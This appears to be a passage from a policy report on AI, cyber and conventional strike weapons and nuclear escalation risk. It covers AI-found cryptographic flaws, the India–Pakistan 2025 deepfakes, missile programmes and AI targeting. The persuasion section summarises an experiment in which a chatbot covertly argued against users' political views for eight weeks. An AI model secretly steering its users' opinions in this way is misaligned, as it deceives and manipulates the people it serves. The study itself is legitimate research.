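Governments and companies expect such capabilities to spread quickly. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance put the timeline at months, not years, in a joint statement in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a similar warning in August from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies about hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure. These are forecasts, and some of the companies sell both the models and the defences, though they are also the organisations that have tested the strongest models.

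It is harder to judge how much this helps an attack on a nuclear command system. Such systems may run on isolated networks with unusual or very old equipment, so an attacker may first need physical access or a spy. The attacker also has to predict what will happen when the code runs. AI can help with that analysis, but it cannot supply a copy of the equipment to practise on. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but hospitals and water companies may take far longer to install a repair than an attacker takes to exploit the flaw.

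AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects communications. Cryptography is mainly used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Proving the sender is especially important for military command, because a computer that accepts a forged signature might install hostile software or treat a false order as genuine.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that the company's researchers found with the Claude Mythos Preview model. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The second works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected systems in use.

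OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced more serious findings on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so repairing a single program will not remove them. The companies had already told the US government, which on 2 December called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

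The two companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, concluded that cryptography did not appear to be about to collapse. Both companies nevertheless plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

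The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any military network is at risk. Armed forces often use separate, classified ciphers for their most sensitive links. But military suppliers, power companies and officials' telephones rely on commercial cryptography, and a state that has recorded their encrypted messages might be able to read them even after the owners change systems.

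The companies faced a version of the left-of-launch problem in reverse, because they wanted defenders to act on the discovery without giving attackers the method. They disclosed that the flaws exist and what to replace, so rival states now know there are flaws to find. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that holding back legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both have added safeguards meant to prevent their models from helping develop such attacks.

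### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing imitates one. Both act on the receiver, so a jammer can stop a drone from using GPS without touching a GPS satellite. Even perfect cryptography cannot prevent jamming, because the signal never reaches the receiver.

A GPS jammer has an advantage over the satellites because it can be much closer to the receiver. Radio power falls with the square of distance, and GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A transmitter 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer, so its signal arrives a million times stronger for the same power. Hills and the curve of the Earth reduce a jammer's reach, and military receivers use special antennas and encrypted signals to resist it. Encryption makes a signal much harder to imitate but no stronger, so it protects better against spoofing than against jamming.

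A jammed receiver usually indicates that it has lost the signal, and its operator can switch to another method of navigation, such as the terrain matching that many cruise missiles use. A spoofed receiver may continue to give a precise but false position. The interference ends when the transmitter stops or the receiver moves away, but by then a drone may have crashed or flown into another country.

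A powerful transmitter is fairly easy to locate from its signal, but its purpose is harder to establish. In spring 2024 the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, in eastern Estonia, for about a month after GPS interference forced two aircraft to turn back. Estonia blamed Russia. The transmitters might have been meant to harass Estonia or to protect Russian sites from Ukrainian drones, and the effect on an airliner would have been the same either way.

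### Attacks on satellites

An attacker can disable a satellite service by targeting the spacecraft, the ground stations that control it, the radio links between them or, as in the Viasat case, the customers' equipment. The most destructive method is to hit the satellite with a missile. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites this way in November 2021, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Such debris can threaten every country's satellites, including the attacker's, for years.

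Early-warning satellites would detect the launch of an anti-satellite missile, which would help identify the country that fired it. Other methods leave less evidence. A laser on the ground can dazzle a satellite's camera, and a more powerful one might permanently damage the sensor. A second satellite can move close enough to inspect, jam or strike the first. If a satellite simply stops transmitting, its owner also has to consider a technical fault, a solar storm or a cyber intrusion.

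The military effect of attacking a satellite depends on how many others do the same job. A network of several thousand communications satellites loses little capacity when one is destroyed, but a country with five early-warning satellites may lose coverage of a whole region if it loses one. Attacks on some of these satellites could also lead to nuclear use because of entanglement, meaning that the same satellites support both nuclear and conventional forces.

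A satellite may cause alarm without doing any damage. Wan gives the example of an unannounced manoeuvre close to a satellite with both conventional and nuclear roles. States have little shared experience of such encounters, so one government may see the manoeuvre as routine while the other sees it as preparation for an attack. Even ministries within the same government may disagree about how to interpret it.

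### False content and the India–Pakistan crisis of 2025

An attacker can also feed people false information, with or without interfering with equipment. In February 2023, hackers made commercial radio stations in several Russian cities broadcast false warnings of missile strikes. The warnings reached civilians, not Russia's military early-warning system, but they show how an intruder can use a trusted source to make false information credible.

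The fullest recent case of false content in a conflict between nuclear powers is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, in April, India attacked what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan on 7 May, in Operation Sindoor. Four days of fighting killed around 70 people. According to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025), this was the first time the two countries had fired missiles deep into each other's territory since both acquired nuclear weapons.

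A deepfake, a false recording made with AI, spread on 8 May. It appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's military spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a real press conference in December 2024. Chaudhry's lips did not match the words, and a detection tool rated the audio as 99% likely to be AI-generated but the footage as mostly real. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) reports that Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, also judged it a fake.

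RNZ (2025) reported that thousands of Indian accounts had shared the video by then. Alt News found that News18 Bangla had broadcast part of it, and that the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal had published stories that treated the admission as real. The Times of India later rewrote its story, and the other three outlets removed their coverage.

Other false claims favoured Pakistan. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) found AI-generated videos and images depicting Indian military losses and humiliations. The Indian outlet Newslaundry, in *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), traced other falsehoods to official sources. Pakistan's state news agency claimed that JF-17s had destroyed an Indian S-400 air-defence system and that India had fired ballistic missiles that landed on its own city of Amritsar.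 The real Chaudhry repeated the claim about Indian missiles on television.

Much of the false material required no AI. Some people passed off a bombing video from Sudan as an attack on an Indian airbase, others used footage of a 2023 naval drill as proof that India had attacked Karachi's port, and others presented video-game scenes as combat. Of the 437 misleading posts on X that the Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73, or 17%, carried a correction written by other users. *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, published by Tech Policy Press, puts the researchers' full sample at 1,200 posts across several platforms and criticises mainstream newsrooms for amplifying propaganda instead of filtering it. The count of posts does not separate AI-generated fakes from recycled footage, so it cannot show how much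 AI added.

General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, told a conference that countering false narratives had taken up 15% of the armed forces' time. The figure is best read as an estimate, not a measurement, but even a much smaller share would be a real burden on headquarters staff during a four-day conflict. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* (2025) describes the falsehoods as mostly Pakistani, whereas The Wire's *Armed forces diverting resources to fight misinformation is a matter of concern* stresses that many came from within India.

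SIPRI researchers have made a much larger claim, that the disinformation created a nuclear danger. Wan writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", with direct nuclear confrontation a possibility. He cites a magazine article about the online battle and a newspaper report of Chauhan's 15% figure as support. Both are evidence of how much false content there was, but neither identifies a decision that it changed. Wan also warns that similar efforts could be more successful in a future crisis, which suggests he does not think these misled the two governments.

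In an earlier, more careful SIPRI statement from June 2025, researcher Matt Korda said that strikes on nuclear-related military infrastructure, combined with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". He did not mention AI in that remark, and he put the physical strikes first. ThePrint presented this risk as a near miss in its headline, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025). In one rumour that directly concerned nuclear weapons, social media users claimed that India had hit a storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India denied the strike, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak.

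Officials on both sides played down the nuclear danger. Chauhan told an interviewer that there was "a lot of space before that nuclear threshold is crossed" and that both sides had behaved rationally, NDTV reported. The Citizen's *The Nuclear Edge* reports that India's foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that Pakistan had done no nuclear signalling, and quotes General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, Pakistan's most senior officer, as saying that nothing had happened "this time". But he also warned that the crisis had made escalation more likely next time, according to The Express Tribune's *Gen Mirza says Pakistan, India start reducing troops after border clashes* (2025).

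These officials had an interest in appearing to have been in control. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026) argues that Chauhan's later account of the fighting exposes the risk of nuclear escalation. Pakistan also gave at least one ambiguous signal. On 10 May its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The crisis may therefore have been more dangerous than the generals said. But the missile strikes are enough to explain that danger, and there is no public evidence that a fake video brought either government closer to using nuclear weapons.

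### What studies of AI persuasion have measured

Experiments are a more controlled way to find out whether AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

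AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, though the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. It moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The advantage came largely from volume. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its persuasiveness closely tracked the number of factual claims it made, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had given them false information. The effect fell from 12.9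 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

A paid participant has agreed to have the conversation, but a government running a covert campaign cannot rely on such agreement. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

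The covert campaign moved support for a specific basic-income proposal by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7 points). A more sensitive three-question scale did show a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

Part of the problem was that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Low exposure does not fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the message was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?*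 (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that strong study results have not led to visible persuasion in the real world.

Neither experiment tested how people respond in a crisis. Both measured opinions on policy (and, in one case, small donations), whereas false content in a crisis often works by reporting an event rather than arguing for a policy. The Chaudhry deepfake could have an effect if viewers believed for only a few hours that Pakistan had lost two jets. Neither study measured how quickly editors repeat such a report, or what officials do when it reaches them alongside radar data, intelligence and pressure from an angry public.

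The results could understate or overstate the effect of false reports in a crisis. Velez and colleagues struggled to get basic income into everyday conversations, but people search constantly for news during a war, so a false report would reach them much more easily. But a commander is unlikely to spend 14 minutes discussing an attack with an anonymous chatbot, and has other sources to check. A closer test would give experienced officials a mix of true and false reports in a simulated crisis, under time pressure, and record their orders.

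## Which states are building these weapons

Governments announce many more weapons than they field. In this comparison, a weapon is "deployed" if military units have it and can fire it, "tested" if it has flown or worked in a trial, and "announced" if there is only a plan or a budget request. Each weapon's status is as of early December 2026.

### The United States

US Strategic Command has wanted a fast conventional weapon for valuable, heavily defended targets since the early 2000s. The Army and Navy now share one missile for this role. The Army fires it from lorries as Dark Eagle, and the Navy plans to fire it from ships and submarines as Conventional Prompt Strike. Bloomberg Government's *US Army Says It's On Track to Deploy First US Hypersonic Weapon* (2025) quoted the Pentagon's test office as saying that rigorous trials had not yet shown Dark Eagle to be effective. Almost a year later,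 Forces News reported that a general had declared the first battery fielded. This meant that soldiers had its four launchers, but did not establish that the weapon works in combat.

The Navy is further behind. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, puts the first flight test from a destroyer in 2027, two years late. In 2020 the Navy estimated the programme's lifetime cost at about $31 billion for 262 missiles; by 2024 the estimate was $41 billion for 224. The Army plans to spend more than $10 billion on another 48 missiles and their ground equipment. Contractors were producing far fewer than the target of 12 missiles a year. Even at the target rate, the two services' 272 missiles would take almost 23 years to build.

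The Pentagon plans to buy cheap missiles in much larger numbers. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an Air Force plan to request more than 27,000 air-launched cruise missiles over five years. Manufacturers have also agreed to deliver about 10,000 ground-launched cruise missiles by the start of 2030. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy more than 12,000 Blackbeard hypersonic missiles if tests and funding allow. It has ordered 50 prototypes so far. Most of the other planned purchases rest on "framework agreements", which set out what the Pentagon hopes to buy but provide no money.

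In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used two newer weapons in combat for the first time: LUCAS, a $55,000 copy of Iran's Shahed drone, and the Precision Strike Missile, a ground-launched ballistic missile.

To disrupt information, US Cyber Command attacks opponents' networks, and the Space Force operates ground-based jammers that can block satellite communications. The clearest American example of declared autonomy is the LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can use its own sensors to find and identify a ship that planners have selected as its target.

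### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the whole United States against every kind of missile attack from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The existing homeland defence has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to defend against a small attack by a country such as North Korea.

The programme's first public goals are narrower than Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it would give priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" states and "coercive decapitation", a surprise attack on national leaders. The Pentagon plans to connect existing defences for this purpose by 2028. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new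 technologies such as lasers.

The difference between the two goals helps explain why the cost estimates are so far apart. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fulfilling the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. Guetlein's estimate is $185 billion over ten years, or $18.5 billion a year. He says outside analysts misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

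Interceptors in orbit are the most contested part. They would hit a missile while its rocket was still burning, before it could release warheads and decoys. A solid-fuel rocket burns for only about three minutes. An interceptor with 150 seconds to fly at an average of 4 kilometres per second can reach targets within 600 kilometres. That is an area of about 1.1 million square kilometres, or 1/450 of the Earth's surface. Because interceptors in low orbit keep moving, the United States would need roughly 450, spread evenly, to have one within reach of a given launch site at any moment. Ten missiles launched together from that site would require about 4,500, even if no interceptor missed. Better orbits could reduce the number, but an opponent could raise it by adding missiles at the same site.

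Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of interceptor components by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Funding is less certain. The White House wanted much of the 2027 money to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without opposition votes in the Senate, but the Senate's Republican leader indicated in September that this was unlikely. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that senators cut the request in November and warned that dependence on reconciliation "threatens" the programme. Golden Dome's deputy director said work was continuing with 2026 funds, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

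### Russia

Russia has the most developed theory of strategic non-nuclear deterrence. In *Lengthening the bridge*, Massicot (2021) reviewed articles in the armed forces' journal *Military Thought* by officers including the commander of the ground forces and a senior General Staff planner. The officers wanted more options between ordinary fighting and the first use of nuclear weapons.

In a regional war, these officers would use precision weapons to halt the enemy's most dangerous conventional operations before the fighting reached the nuclear threshold. In a global confrontation, the targets would include American missile defences, especially those on ships, so that enough Russian nuclear missiles could get through in retaliation. The officers also listed fixed fuel and energy sites as targets. Most of them saw conventional weapons as a supplement to nuclear ones. One article called conventional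 weapons "not a rational military-economic alternative" to nuclear weapons, which do wider damage at lower cost.

The ground forces' commander also argued that ground-launched missiles could carry out conventional strikes without risking Russia's heavy bombers. The bombers carry both nuclear and conventional cruise missiles, so losing them in a conventional war would also weaken the nuclear force. Ukraine demonstrated this problem four years later in Operation Spider's Web, which reportedly damaged around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, according to SIPRI (2026).

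Like the Iskander, Kalibr and Kinzhal, Russia's Zircon is dual-capable, meaning it can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Chatham House describes it as a hypersonic cruise missile with a claimed range of up to 1,000 kilometres. The Kh-101 air-launched cruise missile is conventional but has a nuclear version, the Kh-102. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. President Vladimir Putin then said that a mass attack with several conventional Oreshniks would be comparable to a nuclear strike. He gave no evidence, and the missile fired at Dnipro appears to have carried dummy warheads.

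The war in Ukraine has tested Russia's ability to replace missiles. Most public estimates of Russian missile production come from Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which has reasons to stress both the threat and the success of Ukrainian attacks on missile factories. Romanenko (2026), in *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month*, cites the agency's estimate that Russia makes 55 to 60 Iskander ballistic missiles a month.

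Stocks are harder to establish. One method uses the production dates on debris, since a missile that lands weeks after leaving the factory suggests that few are left in reserve. Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons* (2026) reports that reserves were generally thin, except for the Iskander, since those fired in mid-2026 dated from 2025. The dates suggested a reserve of 180 to 250 Iskanders. Ukrainian intelligence had once estimated nearly 600, but by August its estimate was about 130, Euromaidan Press reported.

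Estimates of Russia's Kh-101 missile production differ. NV's *Ukrainian intelligence data reveals drop in monthly Russian missile manufacturing* (2026) reports that in July an aviation expert used Ukrainian intelligence data to argue that monthly output had fallen from 70 in April to 60. Ukraine's intelligence agency later said Russia had built 87 that month. The Kyiv Independent's *How many more missiles does Russia have* puts the reserve at no more than 100 despite almost continuous production. Whichever output figure is right, Russia is firing Kh-101s about as fast as it makes them, leaving few for the war with NATO that its theorists had in mind.

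The accuracy of Russian missiles has been uneven. In March 2022 American officials told Reuters that some types of Russian guided missile were failing up to 60% of the time, counting those that did not launch or explode. Russia also used old anti-ship missiles against land targets. According to Ukraine, one of these, a Kh-22, killed 46 people in a Dnipro apartment block in January 2023.

Ballistic missiles are getting past defences more easily. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that in one month of early 2026 Ukraine intercepted 64% of cruise missiles but only 30% of ballistic missiles, down from 40% the month before. Ukraine was short of Patriot interceptors, so the figures partly reflect its supplies. They also do not show how close the remaining missiles came to their targets.

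Russia has added the most visible autonomy to its drones. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that the jet-powered Geran-4 has cameras and can keep following its target if it loses contact with the operator during the final approach. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet drones a month. Russia launched roughly that many in November. Officers writing in *Military Thought* had proposed long-range carriers that would use AI to search for new targets and release combat robots, but there is no public sign that Russia has built one.

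To disrupt information, Russia has military hackers, several families of jammers and the Peresvet laser, which Russian officers would use against satellites. The Murmansk-BN jammer targets long-distance radio, and the Krasukha family targets radars on aircraft and satellites.

### China

China probably has the largest land-based conventional missile force. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military estimated that China had about 3,100 ballistic and ground-launched cruise missiles with less than intercontinental range. Some are nuclear or dual-capable. Crews can fit the DF-26, which can reach the American territory of Guam, with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

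According to the Congressional Research Service, China has already deployed the DF-17, which carries a hypersonic glider 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. China has also developed a bomber-launched version of the YJ-21 anti-ship missile. In another test, it put a glider into orbit and then brought it down towards a target. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding the early-warning sensors that face north. However, that system may be meant for nuclear warheads, in which case it would not be an SNNW. Unlike Russia, China has not used any of its modern missiles in war.

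In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force and divided its work among an Aerospace Force for satellites and space operations, a Cyberspace Force for network operations, and an Information Support Force that runs the military's own networks. China destroyed an old weather satellite of its own with a missile in 2007. In 2022 its Shijian-21 satellite towed a dead satellite into a higher orbit. This technique is useful for removing debris, but it could also be used to remove an opponent's satellite.

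China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military tenders, patents and research papers described AI for drone swarms and target recognition. Tenders, patents and papers are better evidence of what the armed forces want than of what they have. Eliason and Lynch's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control, and a New Paradigm* lists "a massive hydrogen fireball weapon" among China's projects, but the known test, in 2025, used a device of about two kilograms.

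The table compares the three countries. Its last row covers only public descriptions, and secret systems may differ.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike systems: deployed | Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles, Precision Strike Missile, LUCAS drones, one Dark Eagle battery | Iskander, Kalibr, Kh-101, Kinzhal, Zircon, Geran drones | DF-17, DF-26 and other ballistic and cruise missiles |
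| Strike systems: tested | Conventional Prompt Strike, from a land launcher | Ground-launched Kalibr in development, with no confirmed test | Glider released from orbit, possibly nuclear |
| Strike systems: announced | More than 37,000 cheap cruise missiles | Up to 700 Iskander ballistic missiles in 2026, per Ukrainian intelligence | Few public production plans |
| Information disruption | Cyber Command, satellite jammers | Military hackers, jammers, Peresvet laser, anti-satellite missile tested in 2021 | Cyberspace and Aerospace Forces, anti-satellite missile tested in 2007 |
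| Missile defence | 44 homeland interceptors deployed; orbital interceptors at ground-test stage | Moscow's defence system and the S-400 deployed | Interceptors tested against ballistic missiles in space |
| Stated purpose | Deter large-scale aggression, hit defended targets quickly | Control escalation before nuclear use, protect retaliation | Defend territory, deter intervention, preserve retaliation |
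| Declared autonomy | LRASM identifies its target ship | Geran-4 follows its target without an operator | Swarms and target recognition, mainly in research and tenders |

### The wider spread

SIPRI found that states are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before. Many of the states building or buying them have no nuclear weapons. The next table lists the main programmes.

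| State | Strike systems and status | Information disruption | Main stated purpose | Declared autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | BrahMos cruise missile deployed, Pralay ballistic missile tested | Anti-satellite missile tested in 2019 | Punish attacks and deter Pakistan and China | Israeli Harop drones that can home in on radars |
| Pakistan | Fatah rockets deployed, Army Rocket Force announced in 2025 | Cyber operations | Answer Indian conventional strikes | Little public detail |
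| South Korea | Hyunmoo ballistic and cruise missiles deployed | Military cyber command | Pre-empt or punish a North Korean nuclear attack | Little public detail for missiles |
| North Korea | Short-range ballistic missiles deployed and supplied to Russia | Hackers, GPS jamming | Deter invasion | AI-equipped attack drones tested in 2025, according to state media |
| Japan | Longer-range Type 12 missiles and American Tomahawks entering service | Cyber defence that can disable attackers' servers | "Counterstrike" once an attack has begun | Rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons |
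| Israel | Air-launched missiles and layered missile defences deployed | Cyber and electronic attack | Destroy threats before they reach Israel | Harpy drone |
| Iran | Ballistic missiles and Shahed drones used in combat | Hackers, GPS jamming | Retaliate against Israel and the United States | Basic Shaheds fly to preset coordinates |
| Turkey | SOM cruise missile deployed, Tayfun ballistic missile tested | Koral radar jammers | Deter attack and rely less on foreign suppliers | Kargu drone, marketed with automatic target tracking |
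| Ukraine | Long-range drones and Flamingo cruise missiles used in combat | Cyber operations, jamming | Weaken Russia's ability to fight | Drones with onboard image guidance |
| European NATO states | Storm Shadow, Taurus and JASSM-ER cruise missiles deployed, missiles with ranges over 2,000 km announced | British, French and German plans for counterspace weapons | Deter Russia with less American help | Varies by country |

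Few of these states match the major powers in satellites or production. Eliason and Lynch say Ukraine's Flamingo has a range of 3,000 kilometres and a 1,150-kilogram warhead, but that its strategic effect depends on whether Ukraine can build enough. They also point out that SNNW are often based close to an opponent and that relatively junior commanders can authorise their use. More states therefore have the means to attack a nuclear power's forces, and more people in those states can decide to do so. Dark Eagle is an exception because its use needs approval from US Strategic Command.

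### South Korea and Poland

South Korea promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it faces North Korea, which has about 60 warheads by SIPRI's estimate. It relies on the United States to retaliate if it suffers a nuclear attack. Some South Koreans doubt that an American president would do so if North Korea could then destroy an American city. Conventional missiles give South Korea a way to respond that it controls itself.

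South Korea calls its plan the three-axis system. The first part, named Kill Chain, would destroy North Korean missiles if an attack appeared imminent. The second would intercept missiles in flight, and the third would punish North Korea's leaders with massive conventional strikes. For the third part, South Korea built the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile that reportedly carries an eight-tonne warhead for destroying deep bunkers.

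South Korea finds it harder to locate North Korea's mobile launchers than to build missiles that can hit them. It completed a group of five military reconnaissance satellites in November 2025, which should pass over a target about every two hours. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 20,000 square kilometres by the next pass, so South Korea still needs American surveillance to keep track of it. Poor intelligence would make a pre-emptive attack less likely to succeed, but South Korea could still launch one. North Korea might then retaliate against American forces for an attack that the United States had not chosen to make.

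Poland, by contrast, wanted such weapons so that it could hurt Russia if NATO's help came late. It had no nuclear-armed neighbour that it could hope to disarm. From 2013 its leaders spoke of a national conventional deterrent, which they called "Polish fangs". Poland ordered 40 JASSM cruise missiles in 2014 and the longer-range JASSM-ER two years later, and it considered buying cruise missiles for submarines.

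As Polish officials worked out what a strike without allies would require, they came to treat the missiles mainly as a contribution to a NATO campaign. Poland could buy missiles and aircraft but depended on NATO allies, above all the United States, to find distant targets and assess the damage. Its first missile order was also small. Even after the United States fired 59 Tomahawks at a single Syrian airbase in April 2017, Syrian aircraft were flying from it again within about a day. Poland has bought many more missiles since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2024 it joined France, Germany and Italy in a project to develop a European long-range missile.

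Supporters argue that such forces strengthen deterrence and reduce the pressure on the United States to threaten nuclear war on behalf of an ally. The benefit depends on the size of the force and the quality of its intelligence. A few missiles without good targeting might alarm Russia without deterring it, while a large force with good intelligence could threaten Russian nuclear bases and make a crisis more dangerous. Russian officials expressed particular concern about the JASSM-ER even when Poland had only a small number. Ukraine's Spider's Web operation has since complicated the lesson from Poland. Ukraine used agents and lorries to smuggle more than 100 drones into Russia and launch them close to the airbases, which replaced much of the allied satellite support and long-range missile capability that Poland would have needed.

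### How each power describes its rivals

The three largest military powers all present their systems as a way to prevent war or survive an attack. Putin said in 2018 that Russia had developed hypersonic gliders because the United States had left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Russia's nuclear-armed Avangard glider would ensure that some warheads reached the United States in retaliation. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American analysts think Russia could also use it for a fast first strike on critical targets, even if the United States had no missile defences.

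The same disagreement applies to Russia's conventional plans. If Russian forces sank an American missile-defence ship to protect their ability to retaliate, they would probably do so before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. An American commander would see Russia removing a defence just before a possible nuclear attack.

China worries mainly about American precision strikes combined with missile defences, and long-range gliders would preserve its ability to retaliate. But China's medium-range missiles also threaten American bases and ships in the Pacific, and Eliason and Lynch cite evidence that Chinese leaders think long-range conventional strikes could break an opponent's will to resist. China is also wary of weapons that South Korea and Japan have acquired with North Korea in mind, since many could reach China.

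American officials describe Golden Dome as protection for the homeland, and one aim of Trump's order was to guarantee the country's second-strike capability. The order also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which in practice means attacking them on an opponent's territory or interfering with their software. China and Russia jointly called the project deeply destabilising in May 2025. The Pentagon's later emphasis on rogue states is unlikely to reassure them, because the 2035 stage is open-ended and they have heard the same explanation for American missile defence since the 1990s.

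These accounts can all be sincere, because the same interceptor or missile can serve either purpose. Rivals therefore judge the weapons by what they could do, and each new system gives them a reason to build more.

Some experts do not consider this an arms race. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2020 that the hypersonic competition was like any other military competition. Others argue that each country is developing gliders for its own needs rather than to match its rivals. That may be true of gliders, but Russia and China would still be responding to American missile defences.

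## How AI finds and selects targets

Satellites and drones collect far more images and signals than analysts can examine, so an army may have a clear image of a missile launcher and never notice it. AI targeting systems sort through this material, suggest what to attack and may also recommend a weapon. Most are decision-support systems, so a person still gives the order to fire.

### From sensor data to an approved target

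Suppose an army is looking for a lorry-mounted air-defence radar. A satellite photographs a farm, a drone films the road beside it, and an aircraft picks up a radar signal from the same district. Fusion software puts the three reports on one map and estimates whether they come from one object or several. If the estimate is wrong, the software can attribute a real radar signal to a farmer's lorry.

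Recognition software then labels what the images contain. Developers train it on pictures that people have already labelled, and it works best on scenes that resemble those pictures. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that, for American operations in Somalia, developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. The software gives each label a score, such as 0.87 for "radar lorry". The score can be treated as a probability only if developers have checked it against known results. Somebody also has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alert. A lower threshold misses fewer radars but flags more ordinary lorries.

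Ranking software orders possible targets by criteria such as importance, how long they will stay exposed and how certain the identification is. People choose these criteria, so a commander who values missile batteries above radars will get a different list from the same data than one who values radars more. Weapon-matching software compares each target with the missiles, drones and aircraft within reach and proposes which to use. After the usual legal checks, a commander approves or rejects the proposal.

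SIPRI divides decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data, predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend actions. In the radar example, fusion and recognition are descriptive, estimating where the lorry will go next is predictive, and ranking and weapon matching are prescriptive. One product may perform all three functions.

SIPRI's researchers point out that a descriptive system can still influence a decision, because its layout and wording affect how an officer reads a situation. Predictions are most reliable when physics governs the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and much less reliable about intentions. If a radar crew switches on its equipment, software may detect the signal perfectly without showing whether the crew expects an attack or is testing a repair.

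### Why most alerts can be wrong

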